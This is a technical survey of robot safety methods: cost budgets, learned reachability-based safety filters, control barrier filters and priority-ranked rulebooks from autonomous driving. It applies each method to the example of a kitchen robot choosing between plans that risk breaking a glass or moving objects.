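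The results on real Franka arms were much more favourable. Each method had ten trials on each of five tasks, with a box in the arm's path. SafeDojo completed 38 of its 50 trials and touched the box in three of those, for a safe success rate of 70%. SafeVLA completed 20 and touched the box in two of them (36%). WoVR, another method that trains in a world model without a cost, completed 33 but touched the box in 22 of them (22%). The paper doesn't give collision counts for the failed trials. The gap between SafeDojo and SafeVLA is too large to be chance, but a single box is easier to recognise than the obstacles on a crowded counter.

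SafeDojo learned about collisions only from simulation. For each group of four tasks, its world model and safety head trained on 1,500 simulated recordings, half of them with collisions. For the real arms, the developers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. This approach avoids damaging the hardware and needs fewer simulated accidents than training directly in the simulator, where one SafeVLA policy went through 4,282 unsafe episodes. The real-arm results suggest that the safety head can recognise an approaching collision with a box even though it never trained on a real collision, but they give no information about glasses, cords or liquids.

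### What contact leaves out

A contact budget gives the wrong answer in the mug example. Plan A will touch the toaster and plan B will touch the chair, but only plan C might break something, because it has a one in ten chance of touching the glass. A budget of 0.2 expected contacts rules out plans A and B and allows plan C.

SafeDojo acknowledges that its yes-or-no collision labels ignore force and near misses. Zhang and colleagues also used yes-or-no costs, because severity depends on the setting. For example, breaking glassware in a laboratory can be far worse than dropping a cup at home.

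Fan and colleagues grade violations by how far they exceed a limit. Their limit for contact force is 200 newtons, which they adapted from a safety standard for robots that work beside people. A violation's severity rises from 0 at 200 newtons to 1 at 400 and stays there, so a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005. They also switch off limits that the task requires the robot to break, such as the limit on tilting a bottle when it has to go into a wine rack. In simulated kitchens, each of nine policies still broke at least one limit in 38% to 56% of its successful runs.

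The same force can be harmless to a pan and ruinous to an egg. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, therefore give each object its own threshold. At every moment, mechanical damage lowers the object's 0-to-100 health score by

$$\Lambda \max(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\ 0)$$

where $F_{\parallel}$ is the contact force along the object's acceleration, as in a blow or a fall, and $F_{\perp}$ is the remaining force, as in squeezing. $E$ is the load the object can take without damage, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly damage builds up beyond that. For a paper cup, which a squeeze harms more than a short drop, $\beta$ would be larger than $\alpha$. Similar formulas cover heat and liquid, so the cost can include a laptop that gets wet without being struck.

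If the budget counts damage, plans A and B use none of it as long as the robot is gentle, and plan C uses 10 points of health on average. But the damage formula needs forces, temperatures and the amount of liquid touching each object. A simulator can supply these values, but a video model can't. A safety head could learn to predict damage instead of contact if its training recordings came from such a simulator, though it would still have to guess from an image whether a pan is hot.

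### Who sets the budget

The researchers in these experiments set the budgets without deriving them from what an owner would accept. Zhang and colleagues used 20% of the cost that FLaRe's policy incurred. For finding an object, this allowed a cost of about 2.3 per episode, or more than two violations per search. They argue that a relative limit avoids an arbitrary absolute one, but it makes the acceptable amount of harm depend on how much harm the earlier policy caused. SafeDojo's budget of 0.2 is an average of predicted probabilities, which has no direct meaning for an owner.

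Girgis and colleagues suggest a clearer unit. If the cost of an episode is 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, the budget is the share of episodes in which the designer will accept a violation. An owner can understand "a broken glass in at most 5% of fetches" and see that it is far too generous, because a robot that fetches ten things a day would break about 180 glasses a year if it used up this budget. For the same robot, one glass a year corresponds to a budget of about 0.00027 per fetch. Testers would need roughly 11,000 fetches without a breakage to show with 95% confidence that a robot stays within that budget, compared with the 50 real trials in SafeDojo.

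The budget is also an average over the homes in the training set, so a policy can meet it while breaking almost nothing in large kitchens and a great deal in cramped ones. A planner could instead limit the predicted chance of breakage in each kitchen, provided the prediction is accurate at such low probabilities.

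## Blocking actions that lead to spills and toppled objects

A cost budget limits a robot's average damage, but it doesn't stop any particular accident. A safety filter checks each action just before the robot carries it out, and replaces only those that would make a failure unavoidable. The designer defines a failure set, which contains the unacceptable states, such as those in which a glass lies on its side.

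### When a failure becomes unavoidable

A filter that reacted only when the very next action would cause a failure would often be too late, because a toppling glass may be past saving before it hits the counter. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds the point of no return. It requires a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative for states in the failure set and positive for all others, and a model $f(s,a)$ that gives the state after action $a$. Every state then has a value:

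$$V(s) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}$$

$V(s)$ is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as well as possible from now on. The recursion takes the smaller of the current margin and the best value the robot can reach through its next action, so a later recovery can't make up for an earlier failure. If $V(s)$ is negative, the robot will enter the failure set whatever it does.

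An empty glass 12 cm tall and 7 cm wide, with its centre of mass halfway up, falls by itself once it leans more than about 30°. In this example, the gripper is too slow to catch the glass, and the margin is 80 minus the glass's tilt in degrees, so a tilt of more than 80° counts as a failure.

| State of the glass | Margin $\ell$ | Best the robot can do | Value $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 80 | Leave it alone | 80 |
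| Tilted 20° | 60 | Let go, so that it rocks back | 60 |
| Tilted 40° | 40 | Nothing, the glass falls | −10 |
| On its side (90°) | −10 | Nothing | −10 |

At 40° the glass is still outside the failure set, but its value is already negative.

The filter uses these values to switch between a task policy and a protective policy. It predicts the state that the task policy's next action would produce. If the value of that state is above a small threshold $\epsilon$, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the protective policy chooses the action that leads to the highest value. In the example, the filter lets the robot tilt the glass to 20° but blocks a push that would tilt it to 40°. The filter needs only the proposed action, so it can also correct a person who steers the robot by remote control.

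### Learning the filter from images

Engineers traditionally write $f$ and $\ell$ by hand, which works for a car near an obstacle but not for flour sliding out of a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced both with learned models. They build their Latent Safety Filter as follows:

1. They train a world model on recordings of the robot, including some failures.
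2. They label the recorded images as safe or unsafe.
3. They train a classifier that turns a latent state $z$ into a positive number if the scene is safe and a negative one if it isn't. This classifier serves as $\ell$.
4. Starting from recorded images, a reinforcement-learning algorithm tries out actions inside the world model and learns both $V$ and the protective policy.
5. On the robot, the world model predicts one step ahead, and the filter compares the predicted state's value with $\epsilon$.

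A latent state has hundreds of entries or more, too many to solve the recursion exactly, so a neural network approximates the solution to a slightly different version:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[V(z')]\big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the predicted next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the predictions if the world model produces more than one. The discount factor $\gamma$, just below 1, ensures that the recursion has a single solution, but it also gives less weight to distant failures. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the margin stays at 40 until an unavoidable drop to −10. The value is still positive if the drop is 23 or more steps away. At 15 actions per second, the rate on Nakamura and colleagues' real robot, a filter with a threshold of zero would detect the failure only about a second and a half in advance.

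### A car, three blocks and an open bag

Nakamura and colleagues began with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, because they could compute exactly which states were safe and compare the filter's results. Using images and the car's heading, the filter classified states as safe or doomed with an F1 score of 0.984 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.987 for a learned filter that received the car's exact position. From 250 starting states in which a perfect driver could avoid the obstacle, the image-based filter's protective policy avoided it in 240, and the policy from the exact-position filter avoided it in 246. When the world model's training data contained no right turns, the image-based filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

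In the next test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block that stood close between two red ones. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but toppling one was a failure. In one recorded accident of 28 steps, the classifier detected a failure only at the end, when the red blocks had fallen. The learned value turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

| Policy | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Neither |
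|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, trained with a penalty for toppling | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Dreamer with a risk filter, looser limit | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Dreamer with a risk filter, stricter limit | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Dreamer with the Latent Safety Filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The risk filter, SQRL, estimates the chance of a future failure and blocks actions for which that chance exceeds a set limit. Tightening the limit from 10% to 5% made the robot almost useless. The Latent Safety Filter did better on every measure, though with 50 trials per method, the decrease from 18 topplings to 10 could be partly due to chance.

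The failure set in this test directly specifies which side effects are acceptable. The robot may touch or nudge the red blocks as long as they don't fall. A contact budget would count every touch, and a displacement penalty would penalize every nudge, even though the robot can hardly reach the green block without touching or nudging the red ones.

The last test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 sequences of random movements, plus 150 in which the robot picked up the bag cleanly and 150 in which it spilled Skittles. A person then steered the arm with the filter on. The filter stopped a sharp pull on the closed end of the bag, slowed a side-to-side swing, and didn't interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

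They also filtered a policy trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag, which never showed that lifting the closed end of an open bag causes a spill. Without the filter, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four runs, and only a single sweet in three of those. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

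The filter also worked with other colours of Skittles bag and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the world model had no basis for predicting how the stiffer bags would move.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Errors in a world model can hide a hazard. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings in which a car never entered a forbidden region. When they steered the imagined car into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that learns from such predictions will classify the region as safe.

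Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. High disagreement $u$ suggests that the training data contained nothing similar. The method adds such cases to the failure set by changing the margin to

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\bar u - u)\}$$

where $\bar u$ is the highest disagreement the filter accepts and $\kappa$ is a scaling constant. To set $\bar u$, Seo and colleagues measured disagreement on recordings they had held back from training and chose a level that such familiar data rarely exceeds.

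In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Across 1,000 starting positions, the policy failed in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with the Latent Safety Filter, and 20% with UNISafe. But most of UNISafe's improvement over the Latent Safety Filter came from an increase in trials that ended in neither success nor failure, from 1% to 8%. Safe successes rose only from 68% to 72%, while the share of filtered actions rose from 7% to 38%.

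Several networks can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone where a simulated car travelled 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement barely changed, and with UNISafe the car hit the obstacle. Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. Their filter then searches all latent states within a radius based on recent errors and uses the lowest value it finds.

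They tested this on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The 480 runs replayed recorded movements, some of which had originally ended with the tomato outside the bin. When the images reached the world model ten steps late, the new filter prevented twice as many of these spills as the best earlier filter. However, the method only responds to errors it has already observed, so it has no warning if the first wrong prediction is about the push that topples a vase.

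### Showing the robot what must not happen

The filters above have a fixed failure set, so a new household rule requires new labels and retraining. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains a single filter that also takes an image of the unwanted outcome as input. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one, and the filter learns to avoid states that resemble it.

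Defining "resemble" is difficult because raw latent states are as poor a guide to resemblance as they are to displacement. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a small network to convert latent states into a form in which similarity depends on the positions of the relevant objects. In simulated driving, the filter classified 8% of the doomed states as safe with this network and 48% without it. With the network, the filter was almost as accurate as one trained for a single fixed obstacle.

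On a real table, a person swept chocolates with a brush held by the robot arm. A photograph marked the forbidden region by showing chocolates in it, and the filter blocked strokes that would have pushed chocolates there. The filter also handled a forbidden region that lay between two regions for which the researchers had trained fixed filters. The fixed filters missed it.

An owner can state a preference more easily with a picture than with a formula, but what the filter blocks depends on the similarity labels. In this experiment the labels measured position, so given a photograph of a toppled cup, the filter would have blocked actions that put any object in that spot, rather than actions that topple cups. The method has worked for pictures like those in the world model's training data but has not been shown to work for others. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*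 (2026) aims to let people state the constraint in words.

### Filters that keep a distance

AEGIS, the filter introduced in *VLSA*, uses geometry instead of a world model. A vision-language model reads the instruction and names the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras measure its shape, and the program draws one ellipsoid around it and another around the gripper. AEGIS then makes the smallest change to the VLA policy's action that satisfies

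$$\dot h \ge -10\,h$$

where $h$ is the distance between the ellipsoids, roughly speaking, and $\dot h$ is how fast it changes. The gripper may approach at 0.5 metres per second when it is 5 cm away and at 0.1 when it is 1 cm away. This kind of rule, a control barrier function, slows the robot gradually instead of switching abruptly to a protective policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) brings similar gradual corrections to latent filters, which requires smoothing the classifier's sudden jump between safe and unsafe.

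In its developers' tests on SafeLIBERO, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes with the policy π0.5 from 17% to 69%. Task success also rose, from 58% to 68%, since objects that the arm knocks over often block the target. In the SafeDojo comparison, however, AEGIS lowered task success, perhaps because the policy there already avoided most collisions and the filter had fewer to prevent.

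*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same type of filter and gave it the obstacles' true positions, which removes perception errors. The results below are for picking up a cube among stationary obstacles.

| Method | Success without collision | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| π0.5 with the geometric filter | 15% | 23% | 62% |
| π0.5 with VLA-Stem | 52% | 23% | 25% |

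The filter prevented most collisions, but in most trials the robot then failed at the task. Small corrections near the cube spoiled the grasp, and larger ones moved the arm into positions the policy had not learned to continue from. VLA-Stem replaces the filter's formula with a small trained policy that follows the shape of the path π0.5 proposes but may detour or wait for a moving obstacle to pass. Training this policy took about 82 million simulated steps, whereas the geometric filter needs no training. On a real arm, VLA-Stem cut collisions from 73–100% of trials to 20–40%, in tests where printed markers showed the camera where the obstacles were.

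*VLSA* also proves that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. The remaining collisions came from naming the wrong object as the obstacle, underestimating the obstacle's size, or hitting it with another part of the arm. Even a perfect version would have the same flaw as a contact budget, because it would keep the gripper away from a toaster it could safely push.

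### Using the recursion during training

*ShieldVLA* applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability while training a VLA policy, so the deployed robot needs no safety filter. Where a learned safety value function predicts that the robot can stay safe, the policy learns only from the task reward. Elsewhere, it learns only to increase its safety value. This avoids SafeVLA's constant trade-off between task reward and safety penalties.

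The method also needs less labelling. For navigation, a vision-language model rates each image on five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. A simple formula then converts the weighted ratings into a margin. Fitting that formula required only one label per episode, which recorded whether anything unsafe had happened.

Across five simulated tasks, ShieldVLA's average success rate was 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's, and its safety cost was about half as large. An episode counted as a success only if the agent finished the task without any violations. On the household fetching task, ShieldVLA succeeded in 49% of episodes and SafeVLA in 34%. When the same value function was applied as an ordinary penalty in a navigation test, success fell from 54% to 33%, so the sorting accounts for much of the gain. Nobody has yet tested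 the method on a physical robot.

### Failures that the camera cannot show

A learned filter can prevent only the kinds of failure that someone has recorded and labelled. Collecting those examples for the bag of sweets meant spilling it 150 times. Causing repeated accidents with heirloom glasses or hot oil would be unacceptable, so examples of the most serious failures are the hardest to collect.

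Labels don't help if the sensors can't distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax on a hotplate and required the wax to stay at or below 72°C. A filter with an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter with an ordinary camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials. A classifier based on the ordinary images was 87% accurate, mainly because most of the images were safe. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, its accuracy was 63%, little better than guessing.

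Training can partly make up for a missing sensor. Kim and colleagues trained another world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. The filter based on this model lifted the pan every time without an infrared camera on the robot, but often earlier than necessary.

In another test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera showed a spill only once it had started. The camera-only model predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues lowered the filter's threshold until the robot spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle. At that setting, the filter also kept the robot from tilting an empty bottle in 82% of trials, compared with 40% for a robot with a touch sensor.

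Reachability theory guarantees safety only if the model and the failure set are exact. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no such guarantee in the real world, because any of the world model, the classifier and the value function may be wrong. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe scene can have the same latent state, so a filter based on that state cannot tell them apart.

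### What a failure set cannot compare

Suppose the kitchen robot's failure set contains only broken glasses. Plans A and B stay well clear of it, so the robot can take plan A, the fastest. But the filter may also permit plan C, which has a one in ten chance of breaking a glass. Latent filters average over the predicted outcomes, so if an intact glass has a value of 1 and a broken one −1, plan C's average is 0.8. With the threshold of 0.3 from the Skittles test, the filter would intervene only if the chance of breakage reached 35%. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several predictions instead of the average. With 20 predictions, this would catch plan C's risk in 88% of checks, provided that the world model predicts breakage as often as it happens.

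Suppose the owner also doesn't want the toaster moved, and adds every state in which an object has moved more than 10 cm to the states the filter must avoid. The filter then blocks plan A. It also blocks plan B, because the recursion keeps the lowest margin along the way, so putting the chair back makes no difference. If the filter still averages its predictions, it allows only plan C, which puts a glass at risk to avoid moving the toaster.

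The size of $V$ doesn't solve this, because the classifier learns to separate safe images from unsafe ones, not to grade damage. If the robot must hit either a plastic cup or a crystal glass, the protective policy picks the collision with the higher value, which may be the one with the glass.

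## Ranking the rules: evidence from autonomous driving

Engineers of self-driving cars also had to decide which of two bad outcomes is worse, because a car often can't follow every rule of the road at once. For example, *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scooter rider fell out of a bike lane in front of a driverless Waymo car. The car couldn't both stay in its lane and avoid the rider, so it swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic.

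Researchers have translated parts of the German traffic code into formal logic, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025). But a car that treats all the rules as equally binding has no basis for choosing which to break when they conflict. The usual solution is to rank the rules, for example by putting "avoid collisions" above "stay in lane".

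### How a rulebook compares trajectories

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) introduced rulebooks, the method that nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule $r$ gives every possible trajectory a violation score, which is zero if the trajectory keeps the rule and grows with the severity of the violation. A trajectory here includes the movements of everyone else on the road.

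Censi and colleagues advise designers to think about what a car should do once it has to break a rule. If the speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding, a car that has already exceeded the limit has no reason to slow down, but scoring the time spent above the limit gives it one. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes. A rule for household robots might score the replacement value of whatever breaks, so that a robot that has to hit either a plastic cup or a crystal glass would hit the cup.

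The priority order is a preorder. One rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or the designer can leave them incomparable. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$ if

$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher-ranked } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In other words, $x$ may violate some rules more than $y$ does, but only if it violates a more important rule less.

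In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car approaches an obstacle and has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and the designer has not ranked them against each other. Path a is therefore worse than all the others, and c is better than d because it is shorter. Neither b nor c ranks above the other, so the car's developers may choose either. If a country's regulator ranks lane keeping above clearance, b becomes the best path, and if it ranks clearance above lane keeping, c does.

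Adding a priority in this way is one of three operations for adapting a rulebook to a jurisdiction. The other two are merging equally ranked rules into one, for instance as a weighted sum, and adding a new rule at the bottom of the ranking. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these operations reverses a strict preference in the original rulebook. A regulator could therefore issue a base rulebook, each country could add its own rules and priorities, and developers could settle the remaining choices.

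### Relaxing the lowest rules first

A rulebook ranks trajectories but doesn't generate them. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, built a controller that searches for the trajectory that violates the ranked rules least, an approach called minimum-violation control. They don't allow incomparable rules. Every rule belongs to a class of equally important rules, and the classes form a single ranking. The controller then works upwards:

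1. It looks for a trajectory that keeps every rule.
2. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest class and looks again, while keeping the violations small.
3. If that fails, it relaxes the second-lowest class alone, and then the two lowest together.
4. It relaxes the highest class only after every combination of lower classes has failed.

The car's physical limits, such as its maximum braking, always apply. If a pedestrian walks into the lane, the controller may let the car drop below the minimum speed or change lanes, because the rules against doing so rank below avoiding a collision. The number of combinations doubles with each added class, from 8 for three classes to 1,024 for ten.

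Xiao and colleagues also use the controller to grade other drivers. A trajectory fails if the controller can find a better one. They acknowledge that this may fail too many trajectories, because a trajectory fails even when the alternative is only very slightly better.

Searching class by class takes time that a moving car may not have. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) therefore gave up strict priority in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Their controller solves a single optimisation problem with four tiers of penalties, for safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency, whose weights are orders of magnitude apart. It took a median of 28 milliseconds per decision and recorded how far it had relaxed each rule. In 150 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, its average compliance with safety and traffic rules was almost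 identical to the human drivers', although its compliance with the speed limit was 2.3 percentage points lower. Because the weights only favour the higher tiers, a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small violation of a safety rule.

A robot that plans by comparing rollouts could keep the rules in strict priority order with little extra computation. The cross-entropy method, which RoboJEPA uses, only needs to pick out the best candidates. It can sort them by the top rule, break ties with the second rule, and so on, without assigning weights to the rules. Reading each rule's violation score from a predicted latent state is harder.

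### Do people judge driving this way?

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested whether a rulebook matches people's judgements. They showed 65 experienced drivers pairs of simulated videos in which a car handled the same situation in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. The study collected 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs across 92 scenarios. A statistical model combined the judgements into one verdict per pair. Experts had written the rulebook, which has 14 rules, without seeing any of this data.

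| Method | Agreement with the combined verdict |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, on the 1,564 pairs it could compare | 78.9% |
| Rulebook, with a decision tree for the other pairs | 78.4% |
| Weighted sum of violations, fitted to the data | 79.1% |
| Random forest, fitted to the data | 82.3% |
| Median annotator | 84.1% |

The rulebook, which experts ranked, did almost as well as weights fitted to the annotators' judgements. In one pair of options, the car hit either a vehicle or a pedestrian. Hitting the vehicle was preferred by 29 of 34 annotators, and the rulebook also ranked it as the better option. The weighted sum and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, which was one of their worst mistakes.

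Some of the remaining disagreement is unavoidable, because the annotators disagreed with one another. But the rulebook and decision tree were also wrong on about 13% of the pairs where more than nine in ten annotators agreed, and the random forest was wrong on about 7% of these. In one pair, the car either passed far too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the second option. The rulebook rated the close pass as better because it ranked driving on the correct side above keeping a safe distance from other vehicles.

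The tests covered only sunny weather on two simulated maps without traffic lights or stop signs, and the videos didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something. The results support ranked rules for ordinary driving conflicts but provide little evidence about unusual ones.

### How context changes the order

No single ranking suits every situation. Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules, which can be ordered in more than $10^{35}$ ways if some may be left incomparable. To make the choice manageable, they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. Their default order is:

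1. safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions;
2. road compliance, such as staying on the drivable surface;
3. safety-enhancing rules, which make traffic safer and smoother;
4. social interpretability, which makes the car predictable to others;
5. precautions against foreseeable risks;
6. progress towards the destination and passenger comfort, which are separate groups at the bottom.

An ambulance on duty might rank progress above compliance with road rules, and so drive against traffic. At a busy junction, being predictable matters more than usual because hesitation confuses other drivers. A car with weak brakes should give precautions and safety-enhancing rules higher priority, so that it keeps a greater distance.

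Chang and colleagues can also fit the order to people's judgements. Their program tries swapping every pair of groups, keeps the swap that most improves agreement, and repeats until no swap helps. On the data from Helou and colleagues, the default order matched people's judgements on 80.9% of pairs. Fitting a separate order to each scenario raised this to 86.0%, the same result as trying every possible order. Part of this gain is probably overfitting, because there are only about 18 pairs per scenario and 24 orders to choose from, and the program was apparently scored on the same judgements it was fitted to.

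In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default rulebook favoured a lane change to keep more distance, but most annotators wanted the car to stay on course. Chang and colleagues suggest that people didn't blame the car, since the pedestrians had approached it. This is the baseline problem again, because a rule that scores only distance penalises the car no matter who closed the gap.

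The wording of a rule can matter too. When Chang and colleagues checked whether the car's centre, instead of its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road, 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed and agreement fell by two points.

They then tested two planners in simulation, on 200 common scenarios and 27 based on reports of real collisions. One planner followed a given path by fixed rules, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning. A search program varied speeds and distances to provoke violations, running each scenario 30 times. Each broken rule added $2^m$ to a run's error, where $m$ is the number of lower-ranked rules, so breaking one rule added more than breaking all the rules below it. The errors below are scaled so that 1 means every rule was broken.

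| Scenarios | Runs with a violation: fixed rules / learned | Average error: fixed rules / learned |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% / 96.9% | 0.127 / 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% / 97.7% | 0.124 / 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% / 96.5% | 0.470 / 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% / 92.7% | 0.265 / 0.105 |

The learned planner broke at least one rule more often in common scenarios, but in near-accidents its average error was at most about half the fixed-rule planner's. Counting violations alone would have hidden most of this difference. The search targeted failures and both planners were basic, so the percentages don't estimate how often self-driving cars break rules on the road.

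### Ranking the three plans

The kitchen robot could use a rulebook with three rules. "Break nothing" measures the expected number of broken objects, "leave things in place" measures the expected displacement of objects at the end of the task, and "be quick" measures the time taken.

| Plan | Break nothing | Leave things in place | Be quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 cm | 12 s |
| B | 0 | 0 cm | 20 s |
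| C | 0.10 | 1.5 cm | 15 s |

If the owner ranks the rules in column order, plan C loses on the first rule, and plan B beats plan A on the second. If the owner swaps the last two rules, plan A wins because it is faster. If the owner leaves those two rules incomparable, the robot may choose either A or B.

Plan C doesn't win under any of the six possible rankings, because A is faster and B is better on both breakage and displacement.

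The result still depends on how the rules are scored. If "leave things in place" adds up all movement, plan B scores one metre. Plan A then wins whenever "break nothing" ranks first, and plan C wins if "leave things in place" ranks first.

### When a tiny violation decides

Under strict priority, the smallest violation of a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. In the kitchen, this could make the lower rules almost irrelevant. In the table, plans A and B tie on breakage, but a world model would rarely predict an exact tie. Suppose that in 1,000 rollouts of each, plan A causes one breakage and plan B causes two. A strict ranking would choose A because of a difference that is probably noise, however much the owner minded about the toaster.

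Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule below a threshold learned from data. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, turns this into a general method for uncertain outcomes. Each rule has a risk measure $\rho$, such as the average violation or the worst case, and a threshold $\gamma$. The rulebook then compares only the excess:

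$$r_{\text{risk}}(x) = \max\{\rho(r(x)) - \gamma,\ 0\}$$

All trajectories below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, so the next rule decides between them.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches people on a pavement. Avoiding a collision ranks first and staying in lane second, followed by keeping traffic moving and keeping passengers comfortable.

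| Option | Chance of hitting someone | Other violations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | Slows traffic slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 0% | Stops traffic, uncomfortable |
| Move 1 m sideways | 0% | Departs from lane |

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians think the car is letting them cross. If the rulebook allows a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed. If it allows less, the car brakes to a stop, unless the lane-keeping threshold lets it move a metre sideways. Slowing gently can be the best option only under risk measures that focus on the worst outcomes, because it makes any impact less severe. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best under every risk measure and threshold.

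Thresholds can also make plan C acceptable again. If the owner accepts a 10% risk of breakage and 5 cm of expected displacement, plans B and C both satisfy the top two rules, and the robot chooses C because it is faster. A limit of one broken glass a year would rule out plan C.

A threshold shifts the problem of tiny violations to displacements just above the limit. If the limit is 19.9 cm, plan A exceeds it by a millimetre, so the robot chooses plan B, which takes eight seconds longer.

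Finding the best policy under thresholds also requires a search. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) develops a search method and tests it on simulated highway merging. The method needs only the risk of each policy it tries and a known limit on how fast the risk changes when the policy changes slightly. Rollouts from a world model could in principle supply the risk evaluations, but the limit may be very high for contact with a glass, because pushing the glass at a slightly higher point can tip it over.

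Equivalence classes are the other way to relax strict priority. Rules in the same class can be traded off against each other, so a large violation of one can outweigh a small violation of another. Xiao and colleagues compare the largest violation score in each class, so the scores need a common scale. In the kitchen, this means deciding whether 20 cm of displacement is worse than eight seconds of delay. Merging the two rules into a weighted sum requires the same decision. The robot chooses plan A if the weight is below 40 seconds per metre and plan B if it is above. No weight makes it choose plan C, because breakage remains in a higher class. A badly chosen weight can therefore cause a few seconds of delay or a displaced toaster, but not a broken glass.

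### From roads to homes

Censi and colleagues describe their method as independent of the domain, and the mathematics does carry over to a kitchen. The evidence that people agree with a rulebook carries over less well to homes, because traffic law supplies many of the rules for driving and drivers share many expectations about how to apply them. Even so, annotators split 60–40 or more evenly on 180 of the 1,682 pairs in Helou and colleagues' study. No law determines whether a robot may move a toaster to save eight seconds, and two people in the same household may disagree about it.

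A base rulebook could still cover the priorities most owners share. A manufacturer could fix "injure nobody" above "break nothing" and let each owner order the rest. An owner's choice between plans A and B shows whether they care more about speed or about leaving things in place. The robot could also learn thresholds from the owner's behaviour. Censi and colleagues propose something similar for clearance distances, which a car could learn from local driving while the safety rules stay at the top.

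New household rules are harder to add. An owner might tell the robot, in plain words if it uses a language model, never to touch the papers on the desk. In general, only rules added at the bottom of the ranking are guaranteed to preserve existing preferences, but this owner wants the rule near the top. Adding it there could change the robot's choices in situations the manufacturer has already tested.

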